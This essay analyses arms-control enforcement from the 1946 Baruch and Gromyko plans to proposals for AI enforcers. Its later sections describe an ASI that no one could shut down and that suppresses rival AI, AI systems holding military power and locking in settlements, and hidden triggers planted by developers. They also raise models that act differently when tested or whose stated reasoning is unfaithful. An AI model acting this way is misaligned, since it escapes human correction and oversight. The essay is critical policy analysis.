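Gromyko's answer to Baruch on 19 June 1946 included a three-page draft treaty, the United Nations' *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946). Under the treaty, states would stop making atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, though only the United States had any. Within six months they would pass laws to punish violators severely. A committee would work out methods of control and sanctions separately. According to the newspaper report *Atomic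 Energy*, Gromyko told the other delegates on 31 July that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that no inspection could guarantee peace.

The American plans, by contrast, put international control before disarmament. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the Authority's first job was to survey the world's uranium and take control of it. Negotiators would decide when the United States handed over its plants and bombs. Baruch said the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after control was working and penalties were in place. He added that a country giving up a winning weapon needed protection from other weapons too, and perhaps from war itself. Read literally, that condition could have postponed American disarmament indefinitely.

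Acheson's committee had insisted on stages. The consultants were reluctant to write about them because they thought a timetable would show distrust of the Russians. Vannevar Bush, the government's wartime science chief, replied that the United States had sent most of its army home, so giving up the bomb in one step would leave the Soviet army dominant. General Groves wanted the stages spelled out to show where Americans would stand "if someone suddenly doublecrossed them". According to State Department records, Baruch told colleagues that Senators Connally and Vandenberg had also been most emphatic about proceeding by stages.

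The consultants reasoned that the timetable might decide whether governments accepted the plan, but would not affect whether it worked. That was true of the finished system, but each stage of the transition would have left some country exposed.

| The process stops after | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| American plan: uranium survey | Keeps its bombs and is still making more | Has shown foreigners its ore and much of its territory |
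| American plan: transfer of mines and plants | No longer owns its plants, but they are on its soil | Has given up its own bomb programme, in return for information and perhaps a plant |
| American plan: disposal of bombs | Has no bombs | Has no bombs, and plants roughly equal to the American ones |
| Soviet plan: ban and destruction of bombs | Has no bombs, but could make more | Has given up nothing that outsiders can check |

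The Soviet Union would have been worse off if the American process had stopped at either of the first two stages. The consultants admitted this in print, assuring American readers that a breakdown during the transition would leave the United States "in a favorable position". That April, the journalist I. F. Stone complained that the plan asked for "an immediate quid for a distant quo".

Disarming first, as the Soviet Union proposed, was less dangerous to the United States than it looked, because the Americans would have kept their plants and the people who knew how to run them. The greater danger was that the United States would keep its promise while the Soviet Union built bombs in secret. The Soviet government conceded that signing the first agreement did not guarantee a second one on control.

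### Wallace's two cards

Henry Wallace described the problem from the Soviet side in his letter to Truman of 23 July 1946. He compared the talks to a card game in which Moscow held only two cards: the Americans did not know how far Soviet atomic research had got, or how much uranium and thorium the Soviets had. The United States held bombs, working plants, long-range aircraft and bases around the world. Yet it was asking the Russians to show both their cards immediately, and would then decide whether to go on playing. Wallace thought Americans in the Russians' position would make a counter-proposal for the record and work on a bomb, as the Russians seemed to be doing.

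In *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence*, Wallace (1946) asked instead for a treaty with "a definite sequence of events". He assumed that the United States had by far the stronger bargaining position, as the newspaper report *Wallace Again* noted. If so, the United States could more safely take the first risk.

Baruch was furious and said Wallace had admitted in conversation to getting the plan wrong, then refused to sign a correction, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Over the Wire*. Wallace was wrong that Washington could set the timetable as it went along, because Baruch had told the UN that the treaty itself would set out the stages. But Baruch never specified when the United States would give up its bombs. The UN commission's majority later proposed that the commission should decide when each stage was complete, which would have left the timing to a body where the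 Soviet Union was nearly always outvoted. Wallace was therefore right that the Soviet Union would have had to take the first risk.

His remedy would not have removed that risk, because a government that had already learned what the other side possessed could still ignore a treaty's deadline for destroying bombs.

### When smaller steps help

A simple model with invented figures shows what a timetable can do. North has bombs, and South has territory that North cannot see into. Each has 12 points of military advantage to give up. If the process stops early, a state's score is what it has received minus what it has given. If the process finishes, the concessions cancel out and each state gains 5 points from a secure peace. A state therefore continues only while the 5 points for finishing exceed what it would gain by breaking off.

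| Timetable | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Largest gain from breaking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect first | South gives 12 | North gives 6 | North gives 6 | 12, for North |
| Disarm first | North gives 12 | South gives 6 | South gives 6 | 12, for South |
| One exchange | Each gives 12 | — | — | 12, for whichever cheats |
| Three exchanges | Each gives 4 | Each gives 4 | Each gives 4 | 4, for whichever cheats |

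Only the last timetable works. If South opens its territory first, North is 12 points ahead and has no reason to give up its bombs for the 5 points it would get for finishing. South can foresee this, so it never starts. Moving at the same moment does not help if the exchange is too large, because a state that takes the other's 12 points and gives nothing is still 12 ahead. With three small exchanges, a state that cheats gains only 4 points and loses the 5 for finishing.

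If the two sides exchange concessions at the same time rather than in turns, there is also less risk in an interruption, because neither side is behind if an unrelated quarrel ends the process between stages. Acheson warned in 1946 that crises unrelated to atomic energy could wreck the plan halfway.

Some concessions are hard to divide. Suppose South's survey is worth 8 points and has to happen all at once. North can make it possible by first giving up bombs worth 4 points. South is then 4 points ahead, and after the survey North is 4 ahead, so neither wants to stop. But if the survey is worth 11 points, no advance concession works. An advance of less than 5 leaves North more than 6 points ahead after the survey, and a larger one gives South a reason to take the bombs and cancel the survey. No timetable works if a single step is worth at least twice what a state gains by finishing.

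The uranium survey was probably a step of this kind for Moscow. Half a survey would have reassured nobody, and unlike scrapping a bomb, which a government can rebuild, a survey could not be undone once foreigners had seen the sites. A timetable also works only if the government would gain from completing it. If Stalin preferred having his own bomb to any agreement, no timetable would have persuaded him.

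### From simultaneous treaties to Open Skies

The UN commission made no progress on the problem in 1947. The Soviet Union proposed an amendment requiring the destruction of all finished and unfinished atomic weapons. The majority preferred the word "disposal", meaning that states would dismantle the bombs and use the explosive material as reactor fuel, and the two sides could not agree on what "destruction" meant. The American delegate said the real issue was who controlled the explosive material, but the Soviet delegate refused to discuss control separately from destruction.

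In the autumn of 1948 the Soviet Union offered to bring two treaties into force at the same time, one banning atomic weapons and the other setting up control. This departed from Gromyko's sequence but still called for one large exchange. A ban can take effect in a day, but an inspectorate needs years to hire staff and learn the territory, so the United States would still have disarmed before anyone could inspect the Soviet Union. The General Assembly instead endorsed the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6.

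In June 1954 Britain and France proposed smaller steps, alternating cuts in armies with limits on nuclear weapons. The Soviet government agreed to negotiate on that basis, but in February 1955 it went back to demanding the immediate destruction of all nuclear stocks. On 10 May it reversed itself and accepted the West's proposed ceilings of 1 to 1.5 million troops each for the United States, the Soviet Union and China. The nuclear ban would begin only after states had made three-quarters of their conventional cuts. This largely answered Bush's objection of 1946, because the Soviet army would shrink before the Americans gave up their bombs.

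Inspection was the weak part of the Soviet proposal. International observers would have watched ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields for signs of a surprise attack, but they could hardly have found hidden bombs there. The Soviets acknowledged in the proposal that a government could make nuclear weapons in secret despite international control. That September the United States put a reservation on all its earlier disarmament proposals while it reconsidered what inspectors could achieve.

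President Eisenhower had meanwhile suggested inspection without disarmament. On 21 July 1955, at a summit in Geneva, he proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange plans of their military installations and let each other photograph them from the air. Khrushchev called this Open Skies proposal espionage. The terms were the same for both countries, but foreigners could already learn a great deal about American bases from newspapers and maps, so the Soviet Union would have given up much more secrecy. American spy planes began photographing Soviet territory without permission in 1956, and satellites did so from 1960.

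### Weapons that states keep

By 1961 the Soviet Union no longer insisted on disarming first, and the dispute had moved to what inspectors could look at. Khrushchev told John McCloy that July that he wanted reductions in stages, with matching verification at each stage, according to the Wilson Center's *Continuation of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961).

McCloy and Zorin left out of their joint principles a sentence that would have let inspectors check that states' remaining forces stayed within the agreed limits. In their letters about that sentence, cited in the US State Department's notes on the talks, Zorin accepted control over disarmament but not control over armaments, which he regarded as legalised espionage.

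Both Washington and Moscow had a reasonable argument. Suppose a state declares 1,000 missiles and destroys 300 of them in front of inspectors. The inspectors know that 300 are gone, but if the state really had 1,400, it still has 1,100, not 700. To check, they have to look for the remaining missiles, and anyone who knows where those are can plan to destroy them. That risk worried Moscow more than Washington, because the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than it pretended, and an accurate count would have exposed that too.

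Louis Sohn developed a possible solution, and the American outline of April 1962 suggested it as one method. Each country would divide its territory into zones and declare how many weapons were in each, without saying exactly where. Other countries would choose which zones to inspect. The inspected country would then reveal where the weapons in those zones were, and inspectors would search the zones. Those zones would stay open to inspection, and inspectors would add more as disarmament went on, until they had covered the whole country.

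If inspectors search 6 of 20 zones at random in the first stage, a state that hides missiles in a single zone has a 30 per cent chance of having that zone searched. If it spreads them over four zones, the chance that inspectors search at least one of the four rises to about 79 per cent. If the declared missiles are spread evenly across all 20 zones, 70 per cent of their locations remain secret after this stage.

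This made inspection divisible, as the three-stage model requires. It would have worked better against large-scale cheating than against a few hidden bombs, which would fit in one zone. Once inspectors had chosen a zone, they would also have had to stop the government from moving mobile weapons out of it. The Soviet Union rejected the method because inspectors would still be examining weapons it was entitled to keep, and the first zones chosen might contain its most important ones.

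### How much inspection is safe

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that this transparency-security trade-off is the main reason states seldom limit their arms. They point out that fear of cheating cannot be the whole explanation, because a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere. A full explanation must include why states refuse to do this.

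In their model, one state may arm in secret and another tries to detect it. Two conditions have to hold. The first is that inspection must catch cheating often enough to deter it:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

Here τ is the chance of detecting an attempt to arm in any one period, λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds, and *k* is the cost of the attempt. *G* is what the cheating state gains if it succeeds, *S* is what the two states save by having a deal, and δ is the weight they give to the next period. The second condition is that inspection must not give the inspecting state such an advantage in war that it would rather use what it has learned than keep the deal. A deal is possible only if some level of inspection is both high enough to deter cheating and low enough to be safe.

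As an example with invented numbers, suppose peace is worth 10 in total. War now would give the inspecting state 5 and the other state 4, and destroy the remaining 1. If the other state armed first, war would be worth 8 to it. An attempt to arm reduces that state's payoff by 0.1 and succeeds one time in five, and δ is 0.9. The first condition then requires a detection rate of at least 61 per cent, but spies alone detect 30 per cent of attempts. The second condition fails if inspection raises the value of war to the inspecting state above about 5.3.

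| Each extra 10 percentage points of detection | Least detection needed | Most detection that is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts 0.05 of the war's value to the inspecting state | 66% | 92% |
| Shifts 0.1 of the war's value to the inspecting state | 71% | 61% |

In the first case the two states can agree on any detection rate between 66 and 92 per cent, but in the second no rate is acceptable to both. The minimum is higher than 61 per cent in both cases because inspection weakens the state that admits it, so that state has more to gain by arming. If inspection revealed nothing of military use, some level of it would always work, however tempting it was to cheat. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to let both states arm, and the main results hold.

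The severity of the trade-off depends on what inspectors have to look for and what else they would see. Plants that produce bomb material are large, few and slow, so checking them reveals relatively little else. Turning the material into weapons is a small job that a government could do at any military base, so inspectors would have to visit many of them. This supports the consultants' decision in 1946 to concentrate on mines and plants, though not the national survey that came with it. A limit of zero bombs also needs more inspection than a limit of a hundred, because a few hidden bombs would make far more difference, so the last stage of disarmament is the hardest to check.

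In June 1946, while Baruch was demanding inspection at the UN, one State Department office doubted that Americans themselves would want to agree to "unhampered inspection of military establishments and means of production".

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods whose arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections France wanted because it feared they would reveal its military weaknesses. The powers did limit construction of large warships, which spies could count without permission.

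Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, five years after the Gulf War, but it kept obstructing inspectors because it believed the United States would use what they learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction helped convince Washington that Iraq was hiding weapons. But Iraq also planned to resume the programmes once sanctions ended, so fear of spying may not have been its only reason for obstructing inspectors.

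The same objection applies to the Cold War cases, since a government that does not want a deal can always complain about spies. The timing of the agreements is harder to explain that way. Proposals to freeze missile numbers failed in the 1960s, but the superpowers limited their missiles in 1972, when both thought they could count each other's by satellite. They accepted inspectors on a large scale only in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, after both came to see the risk to their other secrets as tolerable.

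That treaty also avoided the quarrel over retained weapons by abolishing a whole class of missile, so any that inspectors found after the deadline would be a violation. Counting and destruction overlapped. Inspectors checked the declared numbers within the first three months, watched the missiles being destroyed over three years, and could return for another ten years.

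## Proposals to give enforcement to AI systems

Nearly all the earlier plans relied on people to inspect, judge and fight, and governments repeatedly found reasons to distrust those people. A few AI researchers and lawyers have proposed giving some of this work to AI systems. Under the most ambitious proposals, an AI would have the authority to judge whether states are keeping a security agreement and to act against those that break it. The proposals appear in essays and research papers rather than government documents. Most assume that developers will first learn to build AI that reliably does what they intend, a problem known as alignment.

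### A night watchman

In July 2025 the AI researcher Eric Neyman proposed in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* that the leading powers build one artificial superintelligence (ASI) to keep the peace. An ASI would be much better than people at almost every kind of thinking. Neyman imagines the United States and China racing to build ASI, with war a real possibility, at a time when researchers have largely solved alignment. Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple had considered a very similar idea, under nearly the same name, in 2022.

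The name comes from the night-watchman state, a term popularised by the philosopher Robert Nozick for a minimal government that protects people from violence and theft and keeps its monopoly on force. Neyman's machine would prevent invasions, genocides and large biological attacks, and leave ordinary crime to national governments. If it saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would warn Russia that the attack could not succeed. If Russia went ahead, the machine would destroy the Russian weapons without injuring anyone. The powers that built it might have to supply its first forces, and it could later earn money in the world economy.

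It would also have to protect its position by blocking or auditing any project that might produce a rival superintelligence. It would keep improving itself so the limit on everyone else's AI could rise over time. Nobody could shut it down or change its aims except by a procedure the powers had agreed on in advance.

Neyman would also have the machine stop countries from claiming large parts of space too early, keep AI-enforced dictatorships from becoming permanent, and prevent extortion in negotiations between states. That is a lot for a minimal government. Extortion would be harder to recognise than an invasion, because governments would often disagree about which threats count.

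To win the great powers' trust, Neyman wants them first to negotiate a written specification of the machine's duties. They would then monitor its training closely enough to be sure that it follows the specification and that nobody has hidden other instructions in it. He thinks about half that much assurance is a realistic hope. He also expects hard bargaining over the specification, and suggests that China might require an exception for Taiwan before it agrees.

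A panel of people, AI systems or both could rule on cases the specification does not settle. Or the machine could predict what a given panel would decide, or work out a fair bargain between the powers in proportion to their strength. Changing the machine's duties or retiring it would take a consensus of the major powers, so any one of them could block either step. Neyman does not want the rules to name the United States and China, because they might not matter in a hundred years, but he is unsure how else to define a major power.

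He offers several variations for a world with less trust:

- An American machine and a Chinese one oversee each other's side. The Chinese machine watches the United States and its allies, and the American one watches everyone else.
- Separate systems decide what to do, check that the decision is within the machine's powers, and carry it out.
- The machine uses only diplomacy, because governments refuse to give it weapons.

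The two-machine version does not require a system that both sides trust, but Neyman leaves open what would happen if China invaded Taiwan and the two machines disagreed about whether to intervene.

One reader of the post noted that states now bargain knowing that war is the last resort, so if a machine rules out war, the outcome of every negotiation depends on what replaces it. Present property rights might serve as that replacement on Earth, but nobody owns most of space. Another reader doubted that states lack ways to bind themselves. Governments can already threaten joint retaliation against anyone who breaks a rule and find fairly impartial human judges, but powerful governments have rarely deferred to such judges. This reader thought a machine's main advantage might be that it would carry out decisions without abusing its power.

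*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* describes a less powerful machine, an arbitrator for bargains between advanced AI systems. It would judge whether a party meant to keep a promise but could not punish anyone, which should make it easier to accept. Several parties of similar ability would build it together, so each could be fairly confident that no other had secretly biased it. However, the arbitrator might have to be far more capable than the systems it judged, and it could cost more than the agreements were worth. Greater intelligence might not be enough, since scientists still mostly cannot explain the behaviour of a worm with 302 neurons after years of work.

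### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

The Institute for Law and AI's *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that a state's AI agents follow their government's instructions loyally but refuse any action that would break a particular treaty. The proposal would give no machine power over other states. AI agents are systems that carry out long tasks on their own after someone instructs them in ordinary language. Governments may come to use huge numbers of them for intelligence, logistics, cyber operations and military planning.

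The paper's main concern is agents that are loyal but lawless. Such an agent might break a treaty without orders because it judged that doing so would help its government. Other states could not easily tell whether the government had ordered the violation, and would probably assume that it had. A government that intended to comply with the treaty would then have trouble proving it.

A treaty-following agent would check whether a task violates a treaty before starting it. For example, if a treaty banned cyberattacks on power grids, the agent would run this check when an official asked it to map the weak points of a rival's grid.

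1. The agent notices that the task might breach the treaty.
2. It finds the relevant article and considers whether "attack" could include mapping.
3. If the text is unclear, it consults related agreements and any rulings by the treaty's tribunal.
4. It estimates the chance that the task is a breach, say 20 per cent, and compares this with the risk the treaty allows, say 5 per cent.
5. It refuses, and may suggest a lawful alternative.

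Someone still has to decide what the treaty means. The agents could apply the rules that human lawyers use, which are set out in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under these rules, an interpreter starts from the ordinary meaning of the words in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose, then considers how the parties have applied the treaty since. Alternatively, states could write their own rules of interpretation and set up a tribunal of people whose decisions the agents must follow. The tribunal could also rule on hypothetical cases in advance.

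A tribunal looks safer than the Vienna rules alone, under which each state's agents might choose whichever defensible reading of the treaty suited their own government. States could also plant false evidence about how the parties had applied the treaty. In 2025 researchers found a network of websites publishing up to 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to influence chatbots. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated the network's false stories at least a third of the time.

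The agents would be part of a state's own government, much like civil servants who refuse illegal orders. They would have no legal personality, and their state would be responsible for what they did. The proposal would therefore restrain governments without creating a world police force. It aims to deprive a government of the means to cheat, whereas the enforcer in the earlier calculation deters cheating by catching and punishing it. But it restrains only what the government does through these agents, so a minister who still had human soldiers or hackers could use them instead.

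Other governments would also need to know that the agents remained bound by law. They could compare an agent's weights, the numbers inside an AI system that determine its behaviour, with those of an approved version. They could also require agents to connect regularly to a certified server that audits samples of their legal judgements. Neither check would find agents running in a secret data centre. A group of agents could also split an illegal operation so that each judged its own part lawful.

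There is some evidence that AI can handle the legal work. In 2025 researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the Jessup competition, a leading international law contest for students. They scored from average to nearly perfect, although judges found the legal analysis weaker than the organisation. AI has improved a great deal since then. A harder problem is that an agent's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that AI systems could correctly describe how to identify unwritten international law, but had not used that method to reach their own conclusions. Instead of relying on the written reasoning, states could test the agents on many cases until everyone accepted the answers, but an agent might behave differently when it knew it was being tested.

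Tom Davidson has a related proposal for countries that expect to fall behind. He suggests that middle powers use their remaining economic and military leverage to ensure that any future superintelligence refuses to help the United States or China disempower them. Like treaty-following agents, the superintelligence would protect other countries by refusing its owner's orders.

### Trading weapons for a settlement

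*Freeing Thucydides* goes further and predicts that rival powers might agree to hand over their military strength. The title refers to the Thucydides trap, the danger that an established power will attack a rising one before the rising one overtakes it. The essay credits Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, with the idea that AI could end such traps.

The argument starts from the commitment problem, in which neither side can trust the other to honour a settlement after disarming. An AI system in control of the weapons could enforce the settlement if both sides trusted it to keep the same rules indefinitely. This could work even when they want incompatible things. Suppose one side has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over. War is worth 0.7 × 0.8, or 56 per cent of the prize, to the stronger side, and 24 per cent to the weaker. A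 lottery with the same odds would avoid the destruction and be worth 70 per cent to the stronger side and 30 per cent to the weaker.

AI systems must be able to construct the deal, and people must trust them. Rival systems could inspect each other's weights, keep them in joint custody, or train a successor together. The essay acknowledges that weights alone do not reveal how a system will behave, that one side could sabotage the successor, and that every method of checking must itself be checked. But it argues that the parties need only enough confidence to prefer the deal to the alternative, which might be a preventive war.

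It also predicts that trust will come fairly easily, because by then leaders will already rely on AI to run their armies and economies. The same systems would explain to leaders why the deal was worth accepting. That could make a handover more likely without making it safer, since the leaders would be taking advice about giving power to AI from the systems that might receive it.

The deal could begin small. Each agreement would make the next one easier, until AI controlled nearly all military power. But according to the essay, fast technological change also makes commitment problems worse, and one side might gain a decisive advantage first. One reader objected that fear of losing could start a war before anyone reached a deal.

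*Freeing Thucydides* warns that the settlement would favour whoever was powerful at the time, and might last for ever. If the AI systems were loyal to political leaders rather than to their countries, the leaders could divide the world among themselves and take everyone else's property. The enforcer would not die, and nobody outside the arrangement would be left to overthrow it.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman made the central argument in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person.) They suggested that nations with different values could design AI systems to represent a compromise, then give those systems enough military power to enforce it. They thought such an institution could pursue its goals for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to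 it. They did not think this would always be bad, because people might want to make basic rights permanent or protect a democratic process that could keep changing everything else.

### A draft that leaves enforcement to states

In November 2025 a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that campaigns against building superintelligence, published a more conventional design. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would forbid building Neyman's night watchman, possibly for decades, because the team does not believe anyone knows how to align such a machine.

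The United States and China would lead a coalition and form its first Executive Council. Members would ban training an AI system with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a limit that many leading systems in 2025 exceeded. Training that used between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Members would also restrict research, because better methods had been cutting the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. After four years at that rate, a limit that was safe at first would allow systems that would originally have needed 81 times as much computation.

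Intelligence agencies would look for hidden chips using supply records, electricity consumption and informers, and inspectors would visit known sites. Governments would first respond to a violator with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project by other means. Machines would have only a supporting role. The team hopes that tamper-resistant devices on the chips will eventually report what the chips are doing, so that fewer inspectors are needed.

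*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create an international agency with a council of 15, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. A simple majority could order an inspection, and no member would have a veto.

| | Night watchman | Treaty-following agents | Negotiated transfer | November 2025 draft |
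|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules | The major powers | The states that sign the treaty | Rival powers, through their AI systems | States, led by the US and China |
| Who looks for violations | The machine | Each agent checks its own plans; states check the agents | AI systems | Intelligence agencies and inspectors |
| Who judges | The machine, perhaps with a panel | The agent, perhaps guided by a tribunal | AI systems | Governments |
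| Who uses force | The machine | Nobody | AI systems | Governments |

### What machines are supposed to do better

Supporters first argue that an AI enforcer would be more constant than a government, whose policy can change after an election. The AI system could keep exact copies of its original instructions in many places. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests restarting systems from a tested state before important decisions and having several of them vote. If each of three systems independently made the wrong decision 1 per cent of the time, a majority would be wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time. Voting would not help if all three had the same flaw from their training.

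Machines could also act faster than human enforcers. Electronic circuits send signals much faster than neurons do, and a treaty-following agent would check an action before taking it, so no council would have to meet. Finnveden and his co-authors also expect AI to speed up wars and shifts in power, which would make it even harder for human enforcers to keep up.

*Treaty-Following AI* treats a machine's lack of a career to protect as a danger, because officials who fear prosecution or disgrace may refuse an illegal order or leak it to the press. An AI agent without those fears might obey. A machine would also have no home country, but that would not make it neutral, because AI systems reflect the interests of the companies or governments that build them.

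The builders of an AI enforcer could, however, open it to inspection in ways that would be impossible with a human general. They could run it through thousands of simulated crises, including ones designed to tempt it to misbehave, and examine its internal workings. It is uncertain how much this would reveal, for the reasons *Freeing Thucydides* gives about reading a model's weights.

Finally, a machine might ease the transparency-security trade-off by reporting a verdict without revealing the secrets behind it. It could examine every missile base in a country and tell the other side only whether the country was within the limit. *Treaty-Following AI* cites a partial precedent in the secure facilities where companies let foreign governments examine their source code while protecting it from theft. For missile bases, the inspected state would need proof that the machine had passed on nothing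 else, and its rival would need proof that the verdict had not been falsified.

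## Which historical obstacles a machine enforcer would remove

A machine enforcer that worked as intended would remove or reduce most of the obstacles that came from relying on soldiers and inspectors. It would do much less to settle the disputes over who makes the rules and who has to obey them, which stopped most of the plans since 1919. It would also increase the old danger that the enforcer itself might take over.

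### Soldiers who might die, refuse or arrive late

By 1994, nineteen governments had promised to keep troops on standby for the UN, but none would send them to Rwanda. Each faced the second vote that Kaysen and Rathjens described, on whether to send its own soldiers. With unmanned weapons, no government would have to send soldiers, so *r*, the chance that punishment follows detection, could be much higher.

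Casualties among the enforcer's troops are only one reason to hold back, though. When Acheson predicted in 1946 that punishing the Soviet Union would mean a world war, he was thinking of the whole war. A nuclear state attacked by drones could still fire its missiles at the countries that had paid for the drones. A machine enforcer would therefore remove this obstacle only when the target is too weak to retaliate.

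A machine enforcer would also help with divided loyalties. Under the articles that the five permanent members agreed on in 1947, the commander of a national contingent could consult his own government "on all matters" during a campaign. A machine would have no home government, but one of its developers could hide an instruction that takes effect only when the developer's own country is the target. It would also need data centres on some country's territory. The French never worked out how to protect international airliners parked on a hostile government's airfields, and data centres would be harder to protect because they can't be flown out. A few developers and host governments are easier to watch than thousands of officers, but a single act of sabotage could disable or redirect the entire force.

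Machines could respond within minutes, whereas the Stand-by High Readiness Brigade needed up to 60 days to reach Ethiopia and Eritrea. Machines would have helped more in Haiti, where an approved mission spent nearly two years short of people and money, than in Gaza, where disputes over disarmament and withdrawal caused most of the delay.

Speed also has a disadvantage. If a machine judged 190 states once a day and one in every 10,000 judgements was a false accusation, it would make about seven false accusations a year. A council that takes weeks to act has a chance to find the mistake before acting on it.

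### Inspectors who can forget

A human inspector who searches a base for hidden bombs also learns where the legal weapons are, and cannot unlearn it. A reader of *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* suggested wiping an AI inspector's memory after each search, so that only its report on the agreed subject would leave the site.

In Coe and Vaynman's model of the transparency-security trade-off, revealing less to the inspecting state could allow a deal that would otherwise fail.

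Another reader replied that governments would distrust any promise to search only for biological weapons, and that once they allowed such searches, others would be tempted to use them for other purposes. The inspected government would also need to know that the machine had no second memory or hidden transmitter.

To find out, each side would have to study the machine closely, and it would probably contain some of the most valuable AI secrets in the world. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Jeffrey Ding, examines American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety. Ding found that sharing the more complex safety technologies required close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. A machine inspector would ease the trade-off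 between inspection and secrecy at missile bases but create a similar one when each side inspects the machine.

### Who writes the rules, and with what votes

Even if a machine counted the votes, governments would still have to agree on how many China should have. Eric Neyman, who proposed the night watchman, is fairly optimistic about such bargaining. He points out that the American states settled quarrels over representation and the slave trade in 1787 because a union was so strongly in their interest, and he expects AI to help governments find compromises. Negotiators could use it to test thousands of voting formulas on past disputes and look for one that every government could tolerate. But the American compromise on slavery lasted only about seventy years before eleven states seceded.

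A machine enforcer would also make it harder to leave terms vague, as diplomats often do in order to agree at all. McCloy and Zorin could sign their principles in 1961 because they left the size and weapons of the peace force for later. A treaty can leave such questions open for years, but an armed machine has to either act or stand by when a case arises that the treaty doesn't settle.

One of Neyman's readers asked what the machine should do if China sent police officers to Taiwan to arrest people. Beijing would call that law enforcement, and Taipei would call it an invasion. The drafters would have to either decide the question in advance, which might prevent any agreement, or leave it to the machine.

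Nuclear history suggests that such cases would be common. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, notes that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were about where to draw the line between peaceful and dangerous uses. She adds that governments adopted the controls they were willing to accept rather than the most foolproof ones.

### Judges whom powerful states ignored

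One of Neyman's readers objected that powerful states have rarely deferred to impartial human judges, and the record mostly supports this. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by arming rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours. The United States rejected the ruling and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance. In 2016 an arbitral tribunal rejected China's claim to historic rights over much of the South China Sea. China had refused to take part and did not accept the ruling.

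Powerful states have sometimes obeyed rulings against them. In 1872 arbitrators in Geneva ordered Britain, then the leading naval power, to pay the United States $15.5 million for damage done by Confederate warships that British shipyards had built. Britain paid, but only money was at stake, and a quarrel with the United States would probably have done it more harm.

Whether a machine would do better depends on why governments refuse. A machine that both sides had tested might reassure governments that suspect the judges of bias, but those that simply don't want to lose would find a more impartial judge less attractive, because nobody can lobby it. The Soviet Union had both reasons in 1946. A machine could have addressed its fear of a commission full of American allies, but not its objection to any outside control, which Sobolev described to an aide to Baruch.

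### Are there neutral machines?

Khrushchev's remark that "there are no neutral men" applies to machines too, with a few changes. A machine's makers decide what to reward during training. The text it learns from comes far more from some countries and languages than from others. It also has discretion when its instructions don't cover a situation, as Andrew Cordier had when he closed the Congo's airports in 1960.

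In a 2025 study, the nationality of a model's maker was a poor guide to how readily the model would recommend force. Benjamin Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, gave 400 foreign policy scenarios to seven models from American, French and Chinese companies. The Chinese model, Qwen2, recommended significantly more escalation than OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but so did American models from Google and Meta. All seven treated countries differently to some extent, often recommending less escalation and intervention for Russia and China than for the United States and Britain.

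It mattered more for political content. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. An American agency decided which narratives were misleading, so Beijing would be unlikely to accept the measurement as neutral. Newer models have replaced the ones in both studies, but governments would still argue over who sets the test.

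A machine does have one important advantage over Hammarskjöld's impartial official, in that its bias would be easier to find and correct. Nobody could find out whether Cordier would have closed the airports if that had ruined Kasavubu instead of Lumumba. Testers can give a machine the same crisis thousands of times with the names swapped and see whether its decisions change.

Swapping the names would not reveal every kind of bias. An even-handed order to close the airports would still have hurt Lumumba more. The machine might also detect that it was being tested.

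Correcting one bias may not be enough either. Researchers have found that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can change its behaviour much more widely, an effect called emergent misalignment. One reader of Neyman's essay inferred that a night watchman would probably have values beyond its duties, so signatories could not trust it to be politically neutral. The reader proposed dividing the work among several systems. But if an American machine and a Chinese one had to agree on every action, they could deadlock as Khrushchev's troika would have.

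Partiality would weaken deterrence as well as being unfair. Let *e* be the chance that the enforcer accuses a state that has kept its promises. Because a state that complies also risks punishment, cheating is deterred only if (*q* − *e*) × *r* × *F* > 1. Suppose the machine catches 90 per cent of cheats (*q* = 0.9), always punishes those it accuses (*r* = 1), and imposes a penalty of 2 (*F* = 2). With no false accusations, the left side is 1.8 and cheating does not pay. If the machine is biased against one country and wrongly accuses it 45 per cent of the time, the left side falls to 0.9, and that country does better by cheating.

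### Great powers and the transition

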